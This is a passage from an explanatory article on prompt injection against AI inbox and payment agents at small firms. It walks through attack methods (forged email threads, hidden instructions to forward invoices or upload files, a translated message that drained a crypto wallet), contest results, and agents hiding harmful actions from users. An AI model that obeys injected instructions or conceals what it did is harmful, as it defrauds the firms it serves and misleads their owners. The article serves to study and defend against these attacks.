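But a summary can leave out the facts that would help a reader doubt the amount. Someone who reads the whole email might notice the earlier figure, or see that both "messages" arrived as one email from one sender. Forcepoint checked the summaries for four true facts. All four were missing for the three versions with an instruction, and two were missing for one of the versions without an instruction. A forged conversation was therefore enough to get the false amount into the summary, and the instruction made the summary more likely to omit the true facts.

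The second test has much the same limits as the first. It used one mail program, one layout and no safeguards, and it did not involve a criminal campaign. It also ran at a temperature of zero, so the sixty runs are closer to six observations. 三村 warns against treating the result as a flaw in Claude or Outlook. Still, one working example is enough to show that removing invisible text does not solve the problem.

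A better-designed summarizer could catch this forgery. Mail software records which messages arrived and who sent them. If it gave the model that record separately from the body of the email, the model could check whether the "later message" existed. Gibney recommends keeping headers separate from body text and checking the model's output against the source. Neither measure would have protected the joinery, because the email about the new account did come from the yard's address.

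### An agent that acts and a person who pays

In the $88,000 case, the sender wanted an agent to do something nobody in the company had asked for. In Forcepoint's tests, the model only wrote the summary its user wanted, and the harm would have come later, when somebody relied on it. A firm can limit unrequested actions by restricting what the agent may do, but it is harder to limit the harm from a summary that way.

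Noelle Murata, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, would treat prompt injection as an authorization problem, meaning a question of who is allowed to do what. This works well against hidden instructions to forward mail, because the owner can deny the agent permission to forward or require approval each time. But an agent that summarizes mail only needs permission to read it, which the owner can't remove without giving up the tool, and the person misled by the summary is already authorized to pay the bill.

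The fraud can succeed at the approval step itself. Suppose the joinery's agent prepares a bill and asks the owner to confirm it, explaining briefly that the yard has changed banks. If the model took that explanation from a false email, the owner is relying on the criminal's claim as repeated by the agent. The step gives better protection if ordinary software fills in the approval screen and shows the account number about to receive the money next to the one the firm paid last time. The owner can then see that the number has changed and ring the yard.

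Gibney told ReversingLabs that a summarizer becomes a much more serious target once it can send email or approve requests. That is surely right for any single tool, but across all small firms, tools that only summarize are probably far more common than agents that can pay, so a misleading summary could affect many more firms. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian government's cyber security center, which says criminals often target small businesses because their payment approvals and account changes tend to rely on trust and email instead of independent checks. At such a firm, the summary may be all anyone reads before paying.

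No one with a bill to pay saw a false summary in these tests, so the tests did not measure how many people would have paid. People might trust a summary more than the original email because it comes from their own software, or they might trust it less. An owner who usually pays a supplier €8,000 would probably want to know why the bill had risen to €46,000.

The two kinds of failure also leave different traces. If an agent forwards an invoice, the sent folder normally contains a message that nobody in the firm remembers writing. If a summary misleads the owner, the accounts show only a bill that the owner approved in the usual way. The original email would still contain the false details, but the summary may be gone unless the software kept a copy. Without the summary, the owner may have trouble explaining why the payment looked right.

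## Prompt injection tools for sale and how common attacks are

Whoever sent the $88,000 invoices in October 2026 could have bought a tool to write the part meant for an AI agent. In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements for such tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it interprets the advertisements fairly cautiously.

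### What the forums offer

The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain prompt injections. Proofpoint's example email contains a visible request for financial data, as an ordinary fraud email might, and extra text telling the recipient's agent to upload sensitive files.

The sample PDF looks like a normal confidentiality agreement. The antivirus programs that scanned it found nothing wrong because they look for harmful code, and the file's only harmful content was an instruction to an agent to send out spreadsheets. Proofpoint thinks it is debatable whether an agent would process that instruction.

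The calendar invitations may be a bigger problem for a small firm, because some calendars add invitations before the user accepts them. If the joinery's owner asks an agent what is on this week, the agent may read a stranger's invitation that the owner has never opened. Even an owner who is careful with attachments may not realize that outsiders can add text to the calendar.

Proofpoint calls all of this experimental. It had not seen criminals use injections in email regularly or on a large scale, and it says most reporting on the subject still comes from research and speculation. It cites one real case from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a scam web page contained text meant to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

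An advertisement is also weak evidence of sales. Proofpoint gives no subscriber count or success rate, and a seller on a criminal forum has reason to exaggerate. Sophos, another security company, found forum users selling access to AI chatbots while others asked for help with basic setup. The requests for help could mean the buyers aren't very capable, but people who can't write an injection themselves are also likely customers for a $150 subscription.

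### Eight web pages in a million

The public web is the easiest place to count prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The addresses came from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. After removing tutorials and news articles that only quote such phrases, the researchers counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

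Their larger total of 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages includes results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched these engines specifically for injections, so the extra cases don't help to estimate how common injections are.

| Apparent purpose of the injection | Instances |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop an AI from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
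| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some instances count under more than one purpose. None of the categories resembles invoice fraud, and fewer than one in a thousand instances are attempts to steal data. Many of the people who wrote the prompt injections were defending their own websites against AI programs that copy them.

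Website operators had put about 81 percent of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites. Only 220, or 1.8 percent, were in comments and other user posts. An email to the joinery is more like a comment than a website's own text, because an outsider writes it and someone else's software processes it. By that comparison, very few of the web instances resemble an attack on an inbox.

The injections were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of them. About two thirds of the pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already contained an injection. Researchers at Forcepoint, who ran a separate scan, thought that templates shared across several domains suggested "organized tooling," according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues say their own data do not show coordination. People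 copy jokes and copyright notices from each other, so repetition alone is weak evidence of an organized group.

Google scanned several versions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of the surrounding text, and had people review the results. It found pranks, requests to AI assistants to recommend a business, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Most of the attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that criminals were not yet using them routinely.

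The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. But Google does not publish the starting number, so the total may still be very small. Both scans predate the forum advertisements and the October invoices, so they can't show whether criminals have used the tools since.

Scans like these miss pages behind a login, most social media, and sites that show an injection only to AI visitors. Searching for known phrases also misses injections with unusual wording, and Khodayari and colleagues say they may have missed injections in other languages and in images. They therefore treat their count as a minimum.

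### What models did with the injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They randomly picked 100 distinct injections and had 13 models summarize each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
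| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Small models that received the page as plain text followed 8 percent of the injections, the highest rate of any group. The other groups of models followed between 2.4 and 3.4 percent in plain text. A model that reads the full code of a page can often tell that a passage was invisible to visitors, but converting the page to plain text removes the signs of this. The plain-text rates are more relevant to email than the overall averages, because software may convert a message to plain text before a model reads it.

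Some of the low attack success rates for full web code reflect errors rather than resistance to the attack. The pages were too long for some of the models, so between a fifth and a quarter of those runs produced errors, which stop the attack but also leave the owner without a working agent. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a summary that warns about an injection may still be unreliable.

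These rates may be too high or too low for an inbox agent. They may be too low because many of the injections were attempts at disruption that may never have been tested, and a criminal who wanted money would probably put in more effort. But they may be too high because the models only had to write a summary. Making a model add a strange sentence is easier than making an agent forward a file or schedule a payment, and the tests did not include any such actions.

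### What email companies can see

The evidence on email comes from companies that filter it, because nobody can crawl private inboxes as Common Crawl crawls the web. Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections their employer, Sublime Security, had seen were attempts to make AI security tools classify a bad email as harmless. They wrote this in June, four months before the company observed the October invoices.

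The main example was an email with a fake shared document and a link to a page that stole passwords. The email also contained text that imitated an AI's working notes, apparently to distract a security scanner from the link. An inbox agent might have read that text too, but the text contained no instructions to forward or pay anything.

Sublime Security said in May that injections "in headline form" made up less than 1 percent, apparently of all the injections it saw. It described attacks on agents that manage a mailbox as mostly proof of concept, and did not expect to see many until agent-managed mailboxes became normal.

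However, Sublime uses the term "prompt injection" broadly. The emails it discussed in May contained no instructions, so they were not prompt injections in the strict sense. One sender had padded a scam with text from a sportswear company's newsletter, and another had used a passage from a romance novel, so that an AI filter would mistake the message for ordinary mail. If most of Sublime's cases were like this, true injections in email were rarer than its posts suggest, but the share of true injections that targeted inbox agents could have been well above 1 percent. This can't be checked because Sublime gives no totals.

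Microsoft's data are consistent with this, but they cover only one method of hiding text. The researchers examined a sample of the loan offers that Microsoft's rule had caught and found no instructions for an AI.

Small firms may be nearly absent from the data of specialist companies. An eight-person joinery that relies on its email service's filter sends nothing to Sublime, which can report only what its own detectors flag. Large email providers are better placed to count attacks on small firms because they handle mail for many of them. Google is one such provider, but the count it published in April covered web pages, not email.

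All these methods also leave out simple deceit. If an agent acted on a false email about a supplier's new bank account, the email would count as ordinary business email compromise, or the filter would not count it.

### Why most easy targets escape

Attacks may seem oddly rare if the tools are cheap and many firms are badly protected. Long before AI agents existed, security researchers noticed a similar puzzle: most ordinary internet users neglect some basic precaution, yet most of them come to no harm in any given year.

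Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a criminal who attacks everyone must make a profit on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally let a criminal into that person's bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Many users are therefore safe even though a determined attacker could easily rob any one of them.

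Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as

E[G] − C > 0

where E[G] is the average gain per attack, including all the attacks that fail, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money, as well as the attack itself. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. Bulk email qualifies, but he did not think that phishing based on research about each victim did. His earlier work, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that attacks requiring effort for each user will reach only a tiny fraction of users.

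The criminal's second difficulty is choosing whom to attack. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The criminal then needs some outward sign that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. Firms don't usually announce that they have an agent with permission to schedule payments, so this problem applies to inbox agents too.

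Then the criminal has to collect the money. Herley thought this was the hardest part of stealing from bank accounts, because banks reverse many fraudulent transfers. Criminals need intermediaries to receive the money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each intermediary is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. The Missouri home buyer and the Oregon city both sent money to the same account, which fits this pattern.

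### What language models make cheaper

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will change this calculation. Criminals used to choose between breadth, sending the same crude attack to millions of people, and depth, studying one valuable target. A model can study each of many small targets cheaply, so a criminal could have both.

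They calculate the return on an attack almost as Herley does, multiplying the profit from each successful attack by the number of victims and subtracting the development cost. In their account, models can raise the profit by adapting the attack to each victim, and can also lower the development cost. A model's mistakes matter little to the criminal. If it gets one attempt in ten wrong, the criminal loses about a tenth of the income, whereas a bookkeeper with the same error rate would soon be fired.

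Their most relevant experiment used half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found more than 600 passwords, over 95 percent of them correct. A conventional search tool found about half as many, with under 70 percent correct. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model cost between $60 and $100, which is still less than 70 cents per employee.

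The Enron result suggests that the criminal in the joinery case could have used software to read the timber yard's mail for less than a dollar per mailbox. But the criminal would still have needed to get into the mailbox or get an agent to send its contents. Carlini and colleagues study malware and software bugs, not inbox agents, and concede that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025.

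In the German university trial, each personalized phishing email cost about three cents, which supports them on the cost of writing. At that price, sending a tailored email to each of the 42,000 organizations in the June campaign would cost about $1,260. The cost still rises in proportion to the number of targets, so the attack is not strictly scalable by Herley's definition, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

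A criminal who pays three cents to write each email also has less need to find out which firms have useful agents, and can email every firm instead. One fraud that yielded $5,000 would pay for writing more than 160,000 emails.

It helps much less with collecting the money. If a thousand agents each scheduled a payment, and each receiving account lasted for two transfers, the criminal would need 500 accounts. Herley was writing about stolen bank passwords, and a payment ordered by the firm's own software may be harder to reverse, so the accounts might last somewhat longer. Even so, the supply of accounts would probably limit a mass fraud long before the price of AI did.

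The number of usable agents matters too. Suppose that 1 percent of firms have an agent able to carry out an injection's instructions, and that 8 percent of those agents do so, which was the highest rate in the web tests. The criminal would succeed at eight firms in 10,000. A plain fraudulent email would do just as well if it fooled a person at eight firms in 10,000. The 1 percent is a made-up figure, but the example shows why Proofpoint's explanation is plausible, since people are still the larger market.

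Proofpoint's explanation overlooks that one email can target both people and agents, as the October invoices did. The main disadvantage of adding an instruction for agents is that filters can look for the hidden text, and each additional email they stop leaves one fewer person to deceive. While few firms have agents that can act, adding the instruction may hurt the criminal more than it helps. But the benefit grows with every firm that connects an agent to its mailbox, so the small number of attacks so far is a poor guide to the number in a few years. Google also expects growth, because agents have become more capable and therefore more valuable to hijack.

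### Losses on record

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a small firm losing money because an outsider's message hijacked its AI agent. The closest confirmed loss involved cryptocurrency.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and summarizes them with AI. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a theft in May through Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency. The attacker sent Grok a coded message that led the two agents to transfer 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet.

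According to Giskard (2026), a company that sells testing for AI systems, Grok translated the message, which was harmless in itself, and the translation was an order to send tokens. Bankrbot treated Grok's output as a valid command and carried it out. The attacker sold the tokens immediately. About 80 percent of the money came back, but only after other holders of the token had identified the attacker.

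A small firm could make the same mistake, although this case involved neither email fraud nor a small firm. If one tool reads the mail and another accepts its output as an order, the second tool needs some way to check that a person in the firm wanted the payment. The choice of cryptocurrency also fits Herley's argument, because the attacker didn't need a bank account in someone else's name and, unlike in the Oregon case, there was no bank to question the transfer.

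An agent can lose even more without being hijacked. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that an OpenAI employee created. In February, a social media user asked it for a small donation, and it sent that person its entire holding of one token, worth $441,000. The OECD's monitor lists this as a malfunction. The request was made openly, so a prompt injection filter would have found little, but a limit on payment size would have prevented most of the loss.

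Rescana, a security company, writes that Zscaler and other vendors have seen confirmed cryptocurrency payments to wallets controlled by attackers who used prompt injection. Rescana does not identify the victims. This is weaker evidence than the Grok case because a public blockchain shows that a wallet received money, but not whether an agent or a person decided to send it.

There may have been cases among small firms even though none has been confirmed. To confirm one, an investigator would need the email, the payment record and a log of what the agent read and did in between. The joinery would have the email and the bank statement, but perhaps not the log. Its owner would probably report the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

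No well-documented case of a hijacked agent costing a small firm money had come out by late 2026, which would be surprising if such losses were already large. Security companies have been looking for these attacks and publishing attempts that harmed nobody, and a real victim would be far better publicity for their products. However, a victim may refuse to be named, and some of the firms most at risk are not these companies' customers.

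## Public contests to hijack agents and whether one message works on many

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft from a small firm through a hijacked agent, so most of the evidence on how often hijacking works comes from contests. Entrants try to hijack a test agent for prize money, and the organizers count the successful attempts. A criminal who emails thousands of firms at once has a harder task, because the same message has to work on agents the criminal has never seen.

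### An inbox agent and 461,640 attempts

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest used a simulated inbox agent that could read and send email. Entrants played an outsider who could email the user, and they solved a level if the agent then sent a message the user hadn't asked for. The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that 621 participants made 370,724 submissions and competed for $10,000.

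Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, summarize the four scenarios:

| Scenario | Emails in play | How they reached the model | What the attacker wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | Directly | An unauthorized email |
| 2 | 10 | Directly | An unauthorized email |
| 3 | 10 | Through a search | An unauthorized email |
| 4 | 10 | Through a search | An unauthorized email with budget figures from the inbox |

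In scenarios 3 and 4, software searched the mailbox and gave the model only the emails that matched the user's request. Real agents need a search like this because a working mailbox holds far more text than a model can process at once. The search also protects the user a little, since the model never receives injections in emails that the search leaves out. Scenario 4 is the closest to the joinery's case, where the criminal wanted financial details from somebody else's mail.

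Each scenario was paired with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and five defense settings, for a total of 40 levels. Entrants knew which defense they faced and could adapt to it.

| Defense | How it works | Approximate attack success rate on GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell where it came from | 15% |
| Prompt Shields | A classifier examines the text for injections | 10% |
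| Model as judge | A language model decides whether the email is an attack | 8% |
| TaskTracker | A classifier examines the agent's internal state for signs that its task has changed | 5% |
| All of them together | | 2% |

Cheng and Tsao round these rates and give no counts, so the rates are better read as a rough ranking. The leaderboard is firmer evidence. The top two entrants each solved 36 of the 40 levels. Eight levels combined all the defenses, so each entrant must have beaten the full combination at least four times. Defenses that stop 98 percent of attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying.

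One of the two was a single person, who won without seeing the agent's replies. The winner told Microsoft that the contest would have been more realistic if entrants could read the replies, because "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". A criminal targeting firms that use a particular product can usually buy that product to test on.

In March 2025 Microsoft started a second round with two of the old scenarios and stronger defenses, including a blocklist meant to catch the first round's successful emails and paraphrases of them. The two rounds drew 461,640 submissions in total, 208,095 of them unique. Cheng and Tsao count 41,173 successes in the first round after some filtering, or roughly one submission in nine. Many reused the same text on several levels, and only 22,899 were distinct.

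Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, then sent all 22,899 emails to a newer model, GPT-5 mini, running in OpenClaw with no added defenses, and only 649 (2.83 percent) worked. All of them had worked against an older model, so old injections seem to mostly stop working when the model and the software around it change. But nobody had rewritten the emails for GPT-5 mini, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

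### Thirteen models in one competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a broader competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2 percent). The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

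The scenarios covered agents that write code, agents that operate a computer screen, and agents that use tools such as email or a shop's order system. Attacks succeeded most often against the tool-using agents, which most resemble an inbox agent, at a rate of 4.8 percent. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker tried to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave that email out of its summary.

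In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final answer. The published success rates therefore understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16 percent of attempts, and about half of those also met the other criteria, such as concealment. For Opus 4.5, the action rate works out to roughly 2 percent. A business owner might prefer an agent that reports having forwarded the firm's invoices, but the attacker would still have them.

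Entrants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, though, the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, rather than leveling off as it would have if entrants had been running out of ideas.

### Whether an attack carries over

The competition also tested transfer, meaning whether an attack written for one model also works unchanged on another. Rerunning every attack would have cost too much, so Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on the original 13 models and two more.

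| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

The first row covers 44 attacks, all on the single most robust model. Between 44 and 81 percent of them worked, depending on the model they were tried on. These percentages are shares of attacks, so they don't show how many agents a single message could beat. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

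Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that beats strong safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions, whereas weak models fall for simpler tricks that better training prevents. That seems plausible, but part of the pattern may come from how people compete. Entrants could try an idea on one model and adapt it for the next, so an attack that beat Opus 4.5 may already have worked on other models. The researchers acknowledge that this could inflate the transfer rates.

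The obvious plan for a criminal who doesn't know which model a firm uses is to write for the one that is hardest to hijack. At the competition's rates, one success took about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program could easily make 200 attempts, though that would be a lot for a person to type.

The transfer test changed only the model and kept the conversation, the tools and the harmful action the same. A mass email would also have to work across different products and mailboxes, and there is less evidence that one message can do that. The researchers found one group of 63 successful attacks, all from the same person, that differed by only about a sentence or a few words and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. That person could see each scenario before making those changes, which a criminal emailing strangers could not. But small firms are more alike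 than the scenarios were, and a criminal who wanted old invoices from all of them would have little to change.

### Fifty emails to a working inbox

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to a real Gmail test account. They tested five models with the same 50 emails, which combined ten ways of presenting an injection with five harmful goals.

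| Model | Emails that worked, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 6% |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2% |

Each model was tested once on each of 50 emails, so one more successful attack raises its failure rate by two percentage points. Opus 4.6 failed once and GPT-5.3-Codex failed ten times. If the emails were a random sample of possible attacks, Opus 4.6's true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11 percent, and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 10 to 34 percent. The difference between those two models is probably real, but the three models between them could easily change order in another test.

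Of the five goals, the most relevant to a small firm was to send a summary of recent private mail to an outsider. The others involved cryptocurrency, the server's firewall and running an outside program. None of the five was to pay an invoice.

In LivePI's group chat tests, where a stranger gave the agent an order, all 15 attacks worked on all five models, including the one that had resisted 49 of 50 emails. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw, which gave group members' messages the same label as the owner's requests when passing them to the model. A model can't give a stranger's words less weight if the software presents them as the owner's. An email product with the same mistake could fail for every customer, whichever model it used.

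### What developers report for newer models

Developers have released several generations of models since these contests. Anthropic publishes attack success rates in reports called system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, says the model matched or beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the report. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

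No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that its cheaper Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 did.

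These are large improvements, but they don't show how often attacks on a small firm's inbox would succeed. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, and another company's product may have none of its protections. Results can also vary widely by setting, even for one model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer screen without safeguards, the first attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, the figure by the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent.

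Gray Swan also gave each developer the competition's attacks on its own models so it could strengthen them. Firms benefit from this, but it could make later scores on similar attacks look better than scores on new kinds of attack. According to the same Decoder article, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A rate of zero in 129 scenarios is compatible with that statement, since the true rate could still be 1 or 2 percent on attacks of the same kind, and the result is weak evidence about kinds nobody has tried.

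### Whether small firms get the best models

There seems to be no public data on which models read small firms' email. Some general assistants let the user pick a model, and an owner who runs OpenClaw can connect almost any model. Vendors of bookkeeping or email products usually choose the model for their customers and can change it without the customers noticing.

The prices suggest that many vendors will choose a cheaper model than the best one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2, released in November, at $8 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent handles 100 emails a day and the model takes in 5,000 tokens for each, including the vendor's instructions and the earlier conversation. Input alone would cost $4 a day, or nearly $90 over a working month.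 A vendor that charges $30 a month can't afford that. It might use a small model to sort the mail and save an expensive one for difficult cases. The small model would then be the first to read emails from strangers.

A cheaper model isn't always much easier to hijack. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 and much higher rates for several large models from other developers. Across all the models, general ability correlated only weakly with resistance, and the correlation could be due to chance. The developer's training seems to matter more than size. An owner would learn more about a product's resistance by asking the vendor which model reads the mail than by looking at the price.

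The transfer results mean that a weak model is riskier than its own score suggests. A firm that uses one is exposed to attacks written for that model and to many written for stronger ones.

### Contest rates and field rates

Success rates in a contest and in real attacks have different denominators. The competition divided successes by the number of attempts people made, including experiments by beginners and drafts that nobody expected to work. The rate for real attacks would divide the number of hijacked agents by the number of agents that received a criminal's email, and criminals who can test their drafts first don't send the ones that fail.

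Other features of the contests push the rates up. In Gray Swan's competition, entrants saw the conversation before they wrote anything and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organizers asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run alongside the model, and no attack had to get past a spam filter. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

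Calling the competition's success rates an "upper bound" correctly accounts for the information the entrants had, but not for the selection of attacks that have already worked. When the researchers reran attacks that had worked on at least one model, the success rate was 2.5 percent on Opus 4.5, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. The rates for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about five times those in the competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for a single "very strong" attack on Opus 4.5, also in a Gray Swan test. That is nine times the model's rate in the competition.

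Attack success rates from the contests could overstate the risk to a small firm, because a criminal knows less than an entrant and has to get past more filters. They could also understate it, because a criminal would send only the best message. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The contests also tested only prompt injection, so an agent that believed the timber yard's false email would not have counted as a successful attack.

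### Fifty hijacked actions in a million emails

The contest rates describe only the last step of a mass fraud. The number of hijacked actions a criminal can expect is

messages delivered × share of inboxes an agent reads × share of those agents that may act × compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of agents able to act that do what the injection says. Every input in this example is invented:

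| Step | Invented input | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages delivered | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 inboxes |
| An agent reads the inbox | 5% | 50,000 agents |
| The agent may take the action without approval | 10% | 5,000 agents |
| The agent complies | 1% | 50 hijacked actions |

The August invoice campaign could have been profitable at a rate below fifty in a million. However, a hijacked action is usually worth much less than a payment.

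Because the formula multiplies its inputs, halving any one of them halves the result. Owners can't do much about the compliance rate, which depends on the model and the vendor, but they control whether the agent may act without approval. If half of the 5,000 owners turned on an approval step, the expected number would fall from 50 to 25, provided they read what they approved.

### When every copy fails together

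The figure of 50 is an average, and the actual number could be very different. If each of the 5,000 agents reacted independently, the total would nearly always fall between about 36 and 64. But copies of one product share a model and most of their settings, so a message that works on one will probably work on many others.

Suppose that 1 percent of the injections a criminal might write work on any given product, and that every copy of a product reacts in the same way. The expected number is still 50, but the likely results change completely:

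| The 5,000 agents | Chance that no agent complies | Agents hijacked otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All react independently | practically zero | usually 36 to 64 |
| Ten products with 500 copies each | about 90% | usually 500 |
| One product with 5,000 copies | 99% | 5,000 |

If every agent were the same product, 99 out of 100 mass mailings would achieve nothing and one would hijack every agent that could act, so years without an incident would be weak evidence of safety.

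Failures also cluster in tests of single models. If each very strong attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed within ten attempts about 38 percent of the time, and within 100 attempts more than 99 percent of the time. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6 and 63 percent. Evidently, attacks failed repeatedly in some situations and succeeded early in others.

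The average also assumes that the criminal picks a message at random. If one injection in 100 works on a product, a criminal with their own copy needs about 100 tries on average to find one that works, and can do this before mailing anybody. The expected number for that mailing is then close to 5,000. For a widely used product, the attack success rate therefore matters less than whether a criminal can find any reliable attack.

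Real agents wouldn't fail quite so uniformly. Models have some randomness, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, they did not always work again. For the Claude and GPT models, half or more of them did. At 50 percent, the 5,000 would become 2,500. Mailboxes also differ, so a search might find the criminal's email at one firm and miss it at another, and some owners will have added their own instructions.

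One advantage of a shared product is that the vendor can fix it for everyone at once, so an eight-person firm would not have to find the flaw or install anything. But the vendor has to hear about the attack first, and owners have nothing to report if the agent leaves the action out of its summary. A program can send a million emails in a day or two, and the agents could act on them within minutes of delivery.

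A criminal who found a flaw in a popular product might do better to take information from all its users and then defraud the most promising ones by ordinary means. The shortage of receiving accounts would make it hard to collect thousands of payments at once, but copies of old invoices could all be sent to one mailbox.

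## Agents that run a shop and customers who deceive them

The contests tested only injected instructions, but the joinery lost its money because its bookkeeper believed an ordinary false statement. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's staff spent months telling the agent things that weren't true.

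### Discounts for anyone who asked

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers in Slack, the company's chat program. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and filled the shelves.

Customers mostly got discounts by asking for them. Anthropic reports that the agent issued numerous discount codes, let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from selling cubes for less than it had paid. One employee questioned offering a 25 percent staff discount when nearly every customer was staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

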